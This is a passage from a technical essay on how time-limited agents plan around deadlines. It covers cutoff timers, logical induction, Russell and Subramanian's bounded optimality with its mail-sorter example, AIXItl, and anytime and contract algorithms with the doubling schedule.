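We should give up the second premise, because the agent does not have to simulate the forecast if it already knows how long forecasting takes. For example, it can allow exactly 50 ticks for the forecast and use the remaining time before the deadline for the puzzle. This requires a forecasting routine with a fixed running time. Otherwise, the agent would need another forecast to find out how long the first one takes. Even reading a clock takes time, and the Gödel machine's axioms account for this.

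### Lloyd's test for free will

Lloyd uses the halting problem and the time hierarchy theorem to explain why people feel free. He models a decision maker as a Turing machine that receives a description of a problem and answers yes or no, or never answers. No general method can determine what every such machine will decide, or whether it will decide at all, because the halting problem is undecidable. If failing to answer within a time limit counts as "no", the decisions become computable, but any general method of predicting them must sometimes take longer than the decision maker.

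He then gives the machine a second input, which can hold a description of any decision maker, including the machine itself. He argues that the machine cannot answer every question about its own future decisions, and that with a time limit, answering such questions is less efficient than deciding. In his view, this is why people regard their decisions as open until they have made them, even if the world is deterministic.

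Lloyd turns this into a test with four questions, which one answers about oneself:

1. Am I a decision maker?
2. Do I decide by a process that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I at least partly simulate my own behaviour and that of other decision makers?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

Anyone who answers yes to the first three questions and no to the last is likely to believe in their own free will. A thermostat fails because it is too simple to model itself. A smartphone's operating system comes close to passing, since it allocates memory and processor time to its own operation and has to run its algorithms to determine its decisions.

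Lloyd's theorems are weaker than some of his conclusions. He says that anyone who answers yes to all four questions is lying, but the theorems show only that one cannot predict all of one's decisions. He also writes that predicting people's decisions takes at least as much computation "on average" as making them, but the proof shows only that a general method must sometimes take longer. His own example illustrates the difference. For years, he studied the menu of a restaurant in Santa Fe at length and always ordered the same chile rellenos. He felt that anything was possible until he chose, but his wife always knew what he would order.

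Lloyd mentions that a method may sometimes be wrong, and that better methods can have ever lower failure rates. A forecast that is usually right may be enough for an agent with a deadline.

Other objections concern free will itself. Selmer Bringsjord objected to Wolfram's version of the idea on the grounds that a will may appear free without being free. Krumm and Müller also apply this objection to Lloyd's argument, and add that the speed of a prediction is irrelevant to freedom. They imagine a cook who chooses among thousands of breakfasts, and a computer in a locked safe that simulates him from a perfect scan made the evening before. The simulation may finish before or after breakfast. They argue that the cook's choice must be free in both cases or in neither.

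They think it matters more whether the simulation had to reproduce the cook's thoughts and feelings to get the right result. If every successful prediction requires this, one can call the cook the source of his decision. They conjecture that most computations have this property, but could not settle the question.

I find this objection convincing about free will, but it does not apply to self-timing. An agent at the door needs a fast prediction, because even a perfect forecast is useless if it arrives at tick 501.

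### Upper bounds and cutoffs

An agent that can't predict its exact running time may still be able to prove an upper bound. Suppose a routine checks up to 240 possible answers, takes two ticks for each, and stops when it finds the right one. Even if nobody knows in advance when it will stop, it takes at most 480 ticks. An agent that has to answer by tick 500 can therefore start the routine as late as tick 20.

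A proven bound on the running time of the agent's complete program also covers whatever the agent does after learning the bound, so reacting to the bound can't make the agent exceed it. But such bounds can be far too high. If a routine has a proven bound of 480 ticks but usually succeeds within 100, an agent that plans for 480 may reject useful work it would have had time for.

Some routines have no known bound on their running time, and some never stop. The agent can still run them with a timer that interrupts them at a set tick, as AIXItl does with its candidates. If the timer is set to 490 ticks, the agent knows in advance that the routine will take at most that long, without analysing it or proving a bound, because the timer enforces the limit. This doesn't predict how long the routine would run if left alone.

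None of the four limits prevents an agent from using a timer to stop a program. The timer works on every program, including those that would run forever. It can be much faster than any predictor because it doesn't need to simulate the program. A routine that reacts to forecasts by taking longer still stops when the timer runs out, provided it can't reset the timer. The timer's own overhead can be small and fixed.

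### Learning to forecast long computations

An agent with a cutoff still has to decide which routines are worth starting, and it would help to know how likely each one is to finish in time. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows all the logical consequences of what it knows, including the running time of any program that stops. It therefore can't represent uncertainty about a calculation the reasoner hasn't yet carried out.

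*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) develops a theory for this kind of uncertainty. It describes the reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in the sentence "this program stops within a million ticks" pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70%. The market is open on days 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a slow process of deduction adds newly proved theorems each day.

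Traders look for patterns in the prices and buy or sell accordingly. A trader's computing time on day n may grow only polynomially with n. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit, that is, make unlimited profits from while risking only a limited amount.

Garrabrant and colleagues construct one with an algorithm that, each day, combines a growing number of traders into a single firm and limits how much each can lose. It then searches for prices at which the firm gains at most 2<sup>−*n*</sup> dollars from its trades on day *n*, whatever turns out to be true. Over all days, the firm's gains stay below one dollar, so no trader in it can make unlimited profits. Suitable prices always exist because a trader's orders must change continuously with the price. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, there might be no suitable price.

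Suppose a simple rule produces a new program every day, and program *n* always stops within 2<sup>*n*</sup> ticks. Checking this for program 50 by running it could take up to about 10<sup>15</sup> ticks. If the day-*n* price of the sentence "program *n* stops within 2<sup>*n*</sup> ticks" kept returning to 60 cents as *n* grew, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect a dollar, and repeat. It would gain 40 cents each time and never risk more than 60. The day-*n* price must therefore approach $1 as *n* grows, however long after day *n* the proof arrives.

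The theory covers three other cases that matter for forecasting running times:

- If none of the programs ever stops, the probability that program *n* stops within *f*(*n*) ticks approaches zero. This holds for any computable function *f*, however fast it grows.
- If 70% of the programs stop within the limit, and no efficient method can tell which ones, the probabilities approach 70%.
- Among sentences with a probability of about 80%, about 80% are true in the long run, if that proportion settles at all.

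The last condition can fail. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences that come in groups of 1, 10, 100 and so on, where each group is either all true or all false. A reasoner who cannot predict the groups should assign 50% to each sentence, but after a billion true sentences in a row, its record looks very poor. They prove a stronger result, that the average error approaches zero, for cases where a fast machine can find out how earlier predictions turned out before the next one is due.

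### How fast and how accurate the forecasts are

Garrabrant and colleagues say that a logical inductor learns "in a timely manner", by which they mean that for every margin of error ε, there is a day *N* after which the probability given to sentence *n* on day *n* is within ε of the right value. Nothing limits how large *N* may be. A logical inductor would still be one if all its probabilities on day 23 were set to zero. The theory therefore guarantees nothing about the forecast for any particular door.

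They also prove that no computable function can give, for every provable sentence, a day after which its probability stays above 1 − ε. Such a function could be used to decide which sentences are provable, and thus to solve the halting problem. The halting problem, which rules out a general method for predicting running times, therefore also rules out a general method for knowing when the forecasts become reliable.

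The next day begins only when the algorithm has finished its prices for day *n*, however many ticks that takes, so days do not measure computing time either. A day is like a cycle in AIXI's theory in this respect. Garrabrant and colleagues do not specify the running time, since it depends on details such as the order in which the algorithm lists the traders, but they call it abysmal. The algorithm also cannot limit its computation to the one question that matters for the next decision.

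A logical inductor can nevertheless learn about its own running time, because its daily calculation is a computation. Suppose the calculation for each day *n* takes at most *g*(*n*) ticks, for some computable function *g*. The probability that the inductor assigns to this bound for day *n* then approaches 1 as *n* grows. But the forecast made on day *n* is ready only when that day's calculation is finished, so to know a running time in advance, the inductor has to forecast the calculation for a later day, such as day *n* + 1. The theorem covers this case too.

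Garrabrant and colleagues' results on self-knowledge mainly concern beliefs. A logical inductor learns whether its current probability for a sentence lies in a given range, unless the probability is very close to the edge. It also learns to trust its future beliefs. If it supposes that it will later consider a sentence more than 95% likely, it already gives that sentence a probability of roughly 95% or more under that supposition. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that this trust must rest on slightly imprecise information about the future beliefs, because someone who knew exactly what probability a reasoner would assign to a paradoxical sentence could judge that sentence better than the reasoner does.

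The door provides such a paradox. Suppose the agent meets a new door every day and asks a logical inductor how likely it is to answer in time. If the probability is at least 80%, the agent answers at tick 800. Otherwise, it answers at tick 400. It is therefore in time exactly when the inductor's probability is below 80%. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the probabilities for such sentences converge to 80%. They end up slightly above or below it, and no efficient trader can profit from guessing which. The share of doors that the agent answers in time comes arbitrarily close to 80% again and again.

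A probabilistic forecast can thus remain reasonable where the predictions "in time" and "late" were both false, but it doesn't improve the agent's rule. Even if the forecasts used none of the agent's time, an agent that is in time at 80% of the doors, with a 0.6 chance of opening each of those, would open only 48% of all the doors, while always stopping at tick 500 would open 70%.

### Planning with a cutoff

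An agent can therefore plan around a deadline without predicting its own behavior exactly, as long as it can enforce a cutoff. If it needs up to 10 ticks to stop its work and output an answer, it can set a timer for tick 490 and know that it will answer by tick 500, even if it doesn't know what the answer will be. Its chance of success is then 0.69, only 0.01 less than the best possible.

Forecasts can then help the agent choose what to do before the cutoff, and they don't have to be very accurate. Suppose the agent knows a second method for the puzzle, which always gives the correct answer if it finishes and gives nothing if it doesn't. If the timer interrupts the method, the agent has to guess and is right one time in five. If the method finishes by tick 490 with probability *p*, the agent succeeds with probability *p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), which is better than 0.69 if *p* is above about 0.61.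 An agent that estimates *p* at 0.75 when it is really 0.9 still makes the right choice. If the method takes unusually long, the timer prevents the agent from missing the deadline.

This works only if the design meets three requirements. The routine must not be able to control the timer that interrupts it. The agent must have some answer ready when the timer runs out, so algorithms that gradually improve their answers are useful. The timer must also measure the same time as the door's lock. If the computer overheats and slows to half speed, a timer set to 490 of its ticks goes off too late. A timer on an independent clock would still interrupt the routine before the door locks, but the agent would need to allow twice as much time to output its answer.

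## Bounded optimality: judging the program together with its machine

An agent doesn't have to work out how long to think if its designer has already done so. Bounded optimality is a standard for judging such designs, which Russell and Subramanian defined precisely in 1995. Given a machine, a class of environments and a utility function, the best agent is the program that achieves the highest expected utility when it runs on that machine. The program and the environment advance on the same clock, so a slow program's score includes the effects of whatever happens while it computes.

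The idea grew out of earlier proposals, such as the statistician I. J. Good's in 1971, that an agent should account for the time and effort of deliberation when maximizing expected utility. As Russell and Subramanian read Good, the agent would have to deliberate in the best possible way for every decision. But finding the best way to deliberate also takes time, and it is often harder than making the decision itself. They therefore compare whole programs, because a designer can actually choose a program. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, argues that the notion of a rational action makes no sense for a limited agent, because defining one means saying what the agent should do when it can't calculate what it should do, and that one can only ask which program would do best on average.

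### From program to score

In Russell and Subramanian's model, time passes in discrete steps. A step may be as short as a tick. The path from a program to its score is as follows:

1. The machine *M* runs the program *l* for one step. From the program's internal state and the current percept, it produces a new internal state and an action. If the program hasn't decided yet, the action is empty or repeats the previous one.
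2. Repeating this at every step turns the program into an agent function, Agent(*l*, *M*), which specifies what the agent does at each step for any sequence of percepts.
3. The environment *E* also changes at every step, depending on its state and the agent's action. Together, the agent function and the environment produce a history of states, called effects.
4. The utility function *U* assigns a number to this history.

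The score of a program on a machine in an environment is therefore

$$V(l,M,E)=U(\mathit{effects}(\mathit{Agent}(l,M),E))$$

If the designer faces a class of environments with probabilities *p*(*E*), the bounded-optimal program is

$$l_{\mathrm{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal L_M}\sum_E p(E)\,V(l,M,E)$$

where *L*<sub>*M*</sub> is the set of all programs that *M* can run.

An agent function is a policy for very short cycles in which waiting counts as an action, as in the construction with one-tick cycles. The same program therefore has a different agent function on a faster machine.

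Some of these functions can't be implemented by any program on *M*. Russell and Subramanian call a function feasible if some program on *M* produces its outputs at the right times, while a function is computable if some program produces them eventually. Perfect play in tournament chess, for example, is computable but not feasible.

By contrast, a bounded-optimal program always exists, because a machine with limited memory can hold only finitely many programs, and at least one of them has the highest score. For a computer with 8 megabytes, the number of programs is 2 to the power 2<sup>26</sup>, which has about 20 million digits.

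### Sorting mail before the next letter arrives

Russell and Subramanian constructed optimal programs for a simulated mail sorter. The machine scans the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It jams if it hasn't finished before the next letter arrives. It can read postcodes with any of several neural networks, and the slower networks are more accurate.

A program is a list of networks, which the machine runs one after another on the same image. When a signal announces the next letter, the machine immediately follows the recommendation of the best network that has finished. This prevents jams, but any work on an unfinished network is wasted. A correctly sorted letter is worth 1 and a wrongly sorted one is worth 0. The machine can also reject a letter, which takes no time and is worth at least 0.

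The best program depends on the kind of time pressure:

- If the next letter arrives at a known time, the best program is the most accurate single network that finishes by then.
- If every second costs a fixed amount, it is the single network with the highest accuracy after subtracting the cost of its running time.
- If the next letter arrives at a random time, a list of several networks can be better than any single one.

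For a random arrival time *D*, the value of a list in order of increasing accuracy is

$$V=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Pr(T_i\le D<T_{i+1})\,q_i$$

Here *T*<sub>*i*</sub> is the time at which network *i* finishes and *q*<sub>*i*</sub> is its accuracy. Each term is the probability that network *i* is the last to finish, multiplied by the value of its answer. No network follows network *m*, so *T*<sub>*m*+1</sub> is infinite.

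An example in the paper has three decision procedures with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the first 10 seconds. If the agent runs the first procedure and then the second, they finish after 2 and 7 seconds, so the sequence is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Adding the third procedure to the end doesn't change this value, because it would finish after 14 seconds. The third alone is worth only 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Russell and Subramanian present the sequence of the first two procedures as an optimal program. By their formula, the second procedure alone is also worth 0.25, so the optimum is not unique.

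The mail sorter has 40 networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. A network that runs for *t* seconds has an accuracy of 1 − e<sup>−0.9*t*</sup>, which is 59% for one second, 83% for two and 97% for four. Running a list of networks in sequence can sort more letters correctly than running just one. In a simple example, the next letter arrives after either 2 or 6 seconds, with equal probability, and rejecting a letter is worth nothing. The two-second network alone sorts 83% of the letters correctly. The six-second network is almost perfect but finishes only half the time, so it sorts just under 50% correctly. Running the two-second network and then the four-second one sorts 90% correctly.

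Even if the networks must be in order of accuracy, 40 of them can form more than a trillion lists. Russell and Subramanian proved that some list in this order is optimal, and that the designer can find it by building a table of the best shorter lists. For 40 networks, this takes about 1.3 million steps, ignoring constant factors. The designer does this once, before the sorter starts work.

In the simulation, the optimal list scored highest per second when letters arrived every 10 seconds on average. At that rate, it scored about 7% higher than the best single network on the same hardware. Rules of thumb were less reliable. A network with a 90% chance of finishing in time did poorly when the average gap between letters was three seconds or less. A network with a 50% chance fell far behind when the average gap was more than five seconds. When the average gap stayed at 20 seconds but the gaps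 became more irregular, the optimal list's score barely fell, and its lead over the best single network grew.

### Why exact optimality is fragile

A bounded-optimal program may stop being optimal when its machine changes. In the example with three procedures, the first two together are no longer the best choice once the machine is more than 20% faster. At twice the speed, the third procedure alone is worth 0.455 and the first two together are worth 0.375. A designer who changes the machine therefore has to solve the problem again, even if the environment and the available programs stay the same.

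Even one tick can matter. If two programs differ only in that one doubles a number by multiplying and the other uses a faster instruction, the slower one may miss a deadline and lose its claim to optimality. Ordinary algorithm analysis avoids this problem by ignoring constant factors in running time. Russell and Subramanian define asymptotic bounded optimality in the same spirit. A program *l* has this property if there are constants *k* and *n*<sub>0</sub> such that, for every other program *l*′ and every complexity *n* above *n*<sub>0</sub>,

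$$V^*(l,kM,n,\mathbf E)\;\ge\;V^*(l',M,n,\mathbf E)$$

Here *V*\* is a program's lowest score in any environment of complexity *n*, and *kM* is the same machine made *k* times faster. The program needs only a machine faster by a constant factor to do at least as well as any rival in sufficiently complex environments. A second version of the definition compares average scores over the whole class instead.

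The constant *k* speeds up the machine. Programs control their own running time, so one cannot let them run *k* times longer, and the deadlines don't change. For ordinary problems where only a correct answer counts and faster is better, the definition agrees with the usual notion of an algorithm that is optimal up to a constant factor. Under this definition, a single program can also be asymptotically optimal for many different deadlines, using a construction that doubles the time allowance at each stage.

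But a constant factor can decide whether a program gets through the door that locks at tick 500. A program that always thinks for 800 ticks never gets through on the original machine, where the best program succeeds with probability 0.7. On a machine 1.6 times faster, the slow program would always get through, so it is asymptotically bounded-optimal in the average sense. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with an asymptotically optimal program unless *k* were enormous. With a hard deadline, though, even a small *k* is acceptable only if someone can supply the faster machine.

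### The best program at the door

On a machine that performs one operation per tick, exact bounded optimality gives the right answer for both doors without a compute budget or a penalty for computing time. The best program computes for 500 ticks if the door locks at tick 500, and for 800 to 1,000 ticks if it locks at tick 1,000.

If the agent may meet either kind of door and can't tell them apart, the best program depends on how common each kind is. Thinking for 800 ticks is better than thinking for 500 only if more than 70% of the doors lock late.

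If both doors are equally common and the agent can read the locking time on the door, reading it is worthwhile only if it takes fewer than 250 ticks. If it takes longer, the bounded-optimal program does not represent the deadline.

A bounded-optimal program may not calculate at all. The formula for the chance of success assumes that the agent works on every puzzle from scratch. Suppose instead that the doors show only 1,000 different puzzles and that the machine can store all the answers. A lookup table that finds the right answer in 20 ticks then opens every door, whether the door locks at tick 500 or 1,000. The table has no clock and does not represent the fact that doors lock. Computing its contents may have taken 1,000 × 800 = 800,000 ticks, but that work was done before the agent reached its first door, so it does not affect the score.

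The criterion depends only on the resulting history, not on how the program produced it. It also assumes that the machine runs at a fixed speed that nothing in the environment can change.

### Comparison with AIXItl

AIXItl and bounded optimality both concern the best program under limits on computation, but they set up the competition differently.

| | AIXItl | Bounded optimality |
|---|---|---|
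| Competitors | Programs within limits *l* and *t* that have a short enough proof of validity | All programs that the machine can run |
| Winner | An agent that exceeds the time limit of its competitors | One of the competitors |
| Measure | Claimed reward | Expected utility of the actual history |
| Overhead | Up to 2<sup>*l*</sup> · *t* ticks per cycle, while the environment waits | Every tick passes in the environment |
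| Environments | Unknown, weighted by the universal prior | A class with known probabilities |
| Who searches | The agent, before its first cycle and again in every cycle | The designer, beforehand |
| Constant factor | 2<sup>*l*</sup>, as additional computing time | None, or a machine *k* times faster in the asymptotic version |

AIXItl could itself be a candidate in Russell and Subramanian's competition. It would then have to run all its programs while the environment kept changing. If it finished only after the door had locked, a short program that guesses immediately would beat it.

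In return, AIXItl needs much less information about the world. The designer of the mail sorter knows the accuracy and running time of every network and how often letters arrive. Hutter wanted an agent for cases where nobody knows such things, so he built the search for a good program into the agent. This search makes the agent more general, but it also adds the factor 2<sup>*l*</sup> to its running time.

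That factor resembles the *k* in asymptotic bounded optimality, since both let the favoured program compute more than its rivals. But *k* represents faster hardware in a world whose clock is unchanged, whereas AIXItl's factor represents extra computing time while the environment is paused. The sizes also differ greatly. AIXItl would need a factor of 2 to the power 2<sup>26</sup> to cover every program that fits into 8 megabytes, which is surely enormous in Russell and Subramanian's sense.

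### Who finds the program, and at what cost

The main objection to bounded optimality is that it defines the best program but gives no method for finding it. The search may use more resources than the program saves. *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) notes that optimizing over all algorithms is difficult, and cites Shlomo Zilberstein's 2008 view that the approach had produced very few successful examples and was less promising in practice than other methods.

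A related objection is that an agent unable to solve its original problem must now solve a harder one, which is how best to solve the original with limited resources. *From Bayes-optimal to heuristic decision-making in a two-alternative forced choice task* argues that this is a difficulty only if the agent itself does the optimizing. An observer can use the optimum as a standard for an agent that follows simple rules. Similarly, the mail sorter's designer searches for the list of networks, and the machine only runs it.

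This reply moves the search elsewhere but does not make it easier. Some theories of human cognition hold that evolution has already found a mind that makes good use of limited resources. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* proves that the general problem evolution would have to solve is intractable too. The result doesn't rule out easy special cases such as the mail sorter.

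Russell and Subramanian rely on such cases. They choose a simple kind of machine and a restricted class of environments, find a way to construct the best program, and prove that the construction works. They concede that exact bounded optimality will probably be hard to achieve with a larger choice of programs, which is one reason for the asymptotic version. They also expect learning to play a large part in finding good designs.

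They proved an error bound for learning in the mail sorter and similar agents. Suppose a learning method produces one network for each running time, each within ε of the best possible accuracy for that time, and the estimates of the networks' accuracy are off by at most ε<sub>*q*</sub>. With high probability, the resulting program's value is then within ε + 2ε<sub>*q*</sub> of the optimum. The estimation error counts twice because it can make the chosen list of networks look better than it is and the best list look worse. If the networks are within 1 percentage point of the best and the estimates within half a point, the bound on the loss is 2 points. The designer still has to know the running times and the distribution of deadlines.

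Whether the search is worthwhile depends largely on how often the program will run. A mail sorter that handles one letter every 10 seconds handles 8,640 a day, so a 7% improvement soon makes up for a calculation of a few million steps. For an agent that will meet only one door, a search that takes longer than solving the puzzle is wasted. If the agent has to search while the door is about to lock, it must count the time spent searching, as the Gödel machine must.

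Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, separates the work of using a program from the least work needed to obtain a program with the required abilities, which he calls acquisition depth. One of his examples is a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1. At every step, each cell adds its right-hand neighbour's value to its own, and 1 + 1 counts as 0. To find one cell's value after 1,024 steps, a direct simulation makes 524,800 updates. But most contributions cancel out, so the result is the sum of two of the original cells, 1,024 places apart. A short program can read these two cells in about a thousand moves. The work of discovering and verifying this shortcut counts as part of the acquisition.

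Sunehag also describes a search that is certain to finish. It tries every program up to a set length on a fixed set of training tasks and keeps the one that needs the least total work. Since some programs never stop, it alternates each program with a slow method known to solve the tasks. The slow method on its own is also a candidate, so the chosen program needs no more work on these tasks than the slow method does. But the search itself may take far more work than it saves, and the program may not help with any other task.

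### Adding a universal prior

A designer who doesn't know the probabilities of the environments can use a universal prior instead. Orseau and Ring combined this prior with bounded optimality in 2012. Their agent may use at most *t* computation steps per cycle, and its code and data must fit in *l* bits of memory. In each cycle, the current program outputs an action and the program that will run in the next cycle. The next program may be a copy of the current one, a copy with the latest observation added, or an entirely new program. If the current program doesn't finish within *t* steps, the machine uses default values.

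The value of a program π<sub>*i*</sub> in cycle *i*, after a history *h*, is

$$V(\pi_i,h)=\sum_{a,\,\pi_{i+1}}\pi_i(a,\pi_{i+1}\mid o_{i-1})\sum_{o_i}\rho(o_i\mid h,a)\,\big[\gamma_i\,u+V(\pi_{i+1},h')\big]$$

The first sum covers the actions and successor programs that π<sub>*i*</sub> may output after its last observation. The second covers the observations that may follow, weighted by the universal prior ρ. The bracket contains the utility *u* of the new history *h*′, discounted by γ<sub>*i*</sub>, and the value of continuing with the successor. The best agent is the initial program with the highest value among those within the limits.

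The program can carry an unfinished calculation into the next cycle by storing it in its successor. Suppose the limit *t* is 100 steps per cycle and the door locks after five cycles. The program can output "wait" four times, passing on its partial results each time, and answer in the fifth cycle after 500 steps of computation. Each "wait" is an output to the environment, so the delay from a long calculation is modelled. Within a single cycle, *t* is an externally imposed limit, so the cycles have to be short compared with the deadlines.

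This definition avoids two weaknesses of AIXItl. The chosen program stays within the limits that apply to its competitors, and it is selected for its expected utility rather than the value it claims for itself. Unlike AIXItl, however, the definition doesn't come with an algorithm. Orseau and Ring point out that it is uncomputable, even though the agent it defines is an ordinary computable program. Only finitely many programs fit within the limits, and one of them is the best, but no general method can identify it because the universal prior is uncomputable.

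Because it uses a universal prior, the definition also depends on the choice of universal machine. Leike and Hutter's construction therefore applies here, and a badly chosen machine can make a poor policy optimal under the definition. Orseau and Ring suggest putting everything we know about the world into ρ, and they also allow ρ to be an accurate model of the world instead of a universal prior. This reduces the danger, but the designer must again supply some of the knowledge that bounded optimality required.

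A program in this definition can rewrite itself, but the environment cannot change its code or slow down its machine. Orseau and Ring removed this separation in the same paper by letting the environment compute the agent.

### From human error to language models

Psychologists have used bounded optimality to explain mistakes that look irrational. Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Computational rationality*, suggest that some well-known fallacies result from using limited resources well. For example, a mind that considers only a few interpretations of a sentence saves effort but may hold on to one that later words contradict. In "the old man the boat", many readers first take "man" as a noun and then get stuck.

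Russell remarks that one can show human mistakes to be the product of a well-designed program "if you make enough assumptions". Relying on these assumptions weakens such explanations. An engineer knows the machine and can measure the environment, but a psychologist has to infer the brain's limits and the tasks it evolved for, often from the behaviour being explained. With enough freedom in choosing both, a psychologist can make almost any behaviour look optimal. The explanation is convincing only if independent evidence supports the assumed limits.

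Work on language models has largely replaced explicit construction with training. When Schneider and colleagues train a model on games that continue while it reasons, they are searching for a program that scores well on a given machine in real time. The search covers only one kind of network, and there is no proof that the result is optimal. Wen and colleagues' AgileThinker combines fast reactions with longer planning, similar to the mail sorter's quick and slow networks. Under time pressure, it consistently did better than agents that used only one of the two.

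The right amount of thought can change within a single task. In Tetris, an example from *Realtime-Bench (2026)*, a model can compare many placements while a piece is high above the stack, but has to decide quickly as the piece comes down to leave time for the moves. A shared budget can also limit how much thought a problem should get. In *R³-Bench (2026)*, several problems share one computing budget, so time spent on one is lost to the others. Five of six leading models did substantial work on more than half of the problems, but only one had a rate above 50% for changing its strategy in response to new evidence and the remaining budget.

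Neither benchmark measures how far the models are from bounded optimality. Doing so would require the score of the best program that could run on the same hardware, and nobody knows how to calculate the score for a machine that large.

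## Anytime algorithms and deadlines set by the environment

The designer of the mail sorter had to know how often letters arrive. An anytime algorithm, such as the search in MC-AIXI-CTW, needs less information because it has an answer ready whenever it has to stop. Dean and Boddy (1988) introduced the term in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, which deals with robots that have more time for some decisions than for others.

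In their main example, a robot stands beside a conveyor belt, and someone behind a partition places objects on the belt at irregular intervals. The robot has to classify each object before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer it analyses an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly. But the belt may speed up, or several objects may come into view at once, so no fixed analysis time suits every object.

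### Performance profiles

A performance profile describes how the quality of an algorithm's answer depends on its computing time. Dean and Boddy distinguish several shapes:

- A one-shot profile stays at zero until the algorithm finishes, then jumps to its final value.
- A linear profile rises at a constant rate, either without limit or up to a maximum.
- A profile with diminishing returns keeps rising, but more and more slowly.

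The formula for the chance of success at the door is a performance profile too, with a constant rise up to a maximum.

A robot can use its profiles to decide how to divide its time. Suppose object A reaches the end of the belt in 10 seconds and object B in 4, and both have the same profile with diminishing returns. Dean and Boddy's method works backwards from the last deadline and gives each slice of time to the object that gains most from it. A gets the last 6 seconds because B has left the belt by then, and B gets the first 4 because A already has 6 seconds and would gain less from another second.

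*Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys the control problems that arise when one system contains several anytime algorithms. For example, a robot that first locates obstacles and then plans a route has to split its time between the two tasks. Russell and Subramanian mention that if the parts of such a system form a tree with limited branching, the time needed to find the best split grows linearly with the number of parts.

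### Algorithms that need to know their deadline

An interruptible algorithm can be stopped at any time without warning and still return a useful answer. A contract algorithm must be given its running time in advance. It adjusts its settings to that time, such as how far ahead to search, and may return nothing useful if stopped early. Angelopoulos and Kamali (2020) write in *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* that people still use contract algorithms because they typically need simpler data structures and are often easier to implement and maintain.

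Suppose the agent at the door has only a contract algorithm for the puzzle. If the agent allows it *k* ticks, the algorithm returns nothing until tick *k*, when it returns an answer that is right with probability *P*(*k*). If the agent allows 800 ticks, the algorithm has not returned an answer when the door locks at tick 500.

Russell and Zilberstein (1991), in *Composing Real-Time Systems*, proposed a remedy that works for every contract algorithm. The agent runs the algorithm repeatedly, with running times of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on (each run is called a contract), and keeps the answer from the last completed run.

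The contract of length 2<sup>*i*</sup> finishes at time 1 + 2 + … + 2<sup>*i*</sup> = 2<sup>*i*+1</sup> − 1. The next one finishes at 2<sup>*i*+2</sup> − 1, and until then the agent has to rely on the answer from the contract of length 2<sup>*i*</sup>. The worst time *T* for an interruption is therefore just before the next contract finishes. Even then,

$$\frac{T}{2^i}<\frac{2^{i+2}-1}{2^i}=4-2^{-i}<4$$

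so the longest completed contract is always longer than *T*/4. In the worst case, about half the time goes to the unfinished contract and a quarter to earlier contracts whose answers the agent no longer needs. A machine four times faster makes up for the loss.

If the door locks at tick 500, the 128-tick contract has finished at tick 255, but the 256-tick contract would need until tick 511. The agent's best answer is then right with probability 0.328, compared with 0.7 if it had known the deadline. On a machine four times faster, the agent can carry out 2,000 operations before the door locks. That is enough to complete a 512-operation contract, which raises the probability to 0.712.

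### Why no schedule does better than four

If each contract is *a* times as long as the last, the factor is *a*²/(*a* − 1). It is 4.5 for both *a* = 1.5 and *a* = 3, and its minimum is 4, at *a* = 2. *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* (Zilberstein et al., 1999) shows that no other sequence improves on this with a single processor. *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins et al., 2002) gives a more general proof.

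Suppose some schedule of increasing contracts achieved a factor *R* below 4. Let *H*<sub>*k*</sub> be the time at which contract *k* finishes, so that its length is *H*<sub>*k*</sub> − *H*<sub>*k*−1</sub>. An interruption just before the next contract finishes requires

$$H_{k+1}\le R\,(H_k-H_{k-1})$$

Now let *P*<sub>*k*</sub> = *H*<sub>*k*+1</sub>/*H*<sub>*k*</sub> be the factor by which the finishing time grows. Dividing by *H*<sub>*k*</sub> gives

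$$P_k\le R\left(1-\frac{1}{P_{k-1}}\right)$$

If *R* is below 4, the right-hand side is smaller than *P*<sub>*k*−1</sub>, because *x*² − *Rx* + *R* is positive for every *x*. The growth factors therefore keep falling. They can't fall below 1, so they approach some limit *d*. But *d* would have to satisfy *d* ≤ *R*(1 − 1/*d*), which is impossible for the same reason, so no such schedule exists.

More processors reduce the loss. Bernstein and colleagues' formula gives a best possible factor of about 2.6 with two processors and 1.4 with ten. The guarantee also needs some minimum time before the first interruption, because no schedule has a bounded factor if the interruption can come arbitrarily early (*Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, 2025).

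A forecast of the deadline helps too. Angelopoulos and Kamali scale the doubling schedule so that one contract finishes exactly at the forecast time. If the forecast is correct, that contract has taken up half of the time, and the factor is 2. But if the interruption comes a moment early, the contract is unfinished and the factor can be 4 again. It is safer to aim 10% early, which gives a factor of about 2.2 for a correct forecast and no higher if the interruption comes up to 10% too soon. A designer who accepts a worst case of 4.5 can make each contract three times as long as the last, instead of twice, which lowers the factor for a correct forecast to 1.5.

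### One program for many kinds of deadline

Russell and Subramanian use the doubling schedule to build a program that is asymptotically bounded-optimal whatever the deadline, meaning that it needs only a machine faster by a constant factor to match the best program for that deadline. For each of the fixed deadlines ε, 2ε, 4ε and so on, where ε is very short, they choose a program that is asymptotically bounded-optimal. The universal program runs these one after another and checks after each whether to stop. If none of them needs a machine more than *k* times faster, the universal program needs one at most 4*k* times faster.

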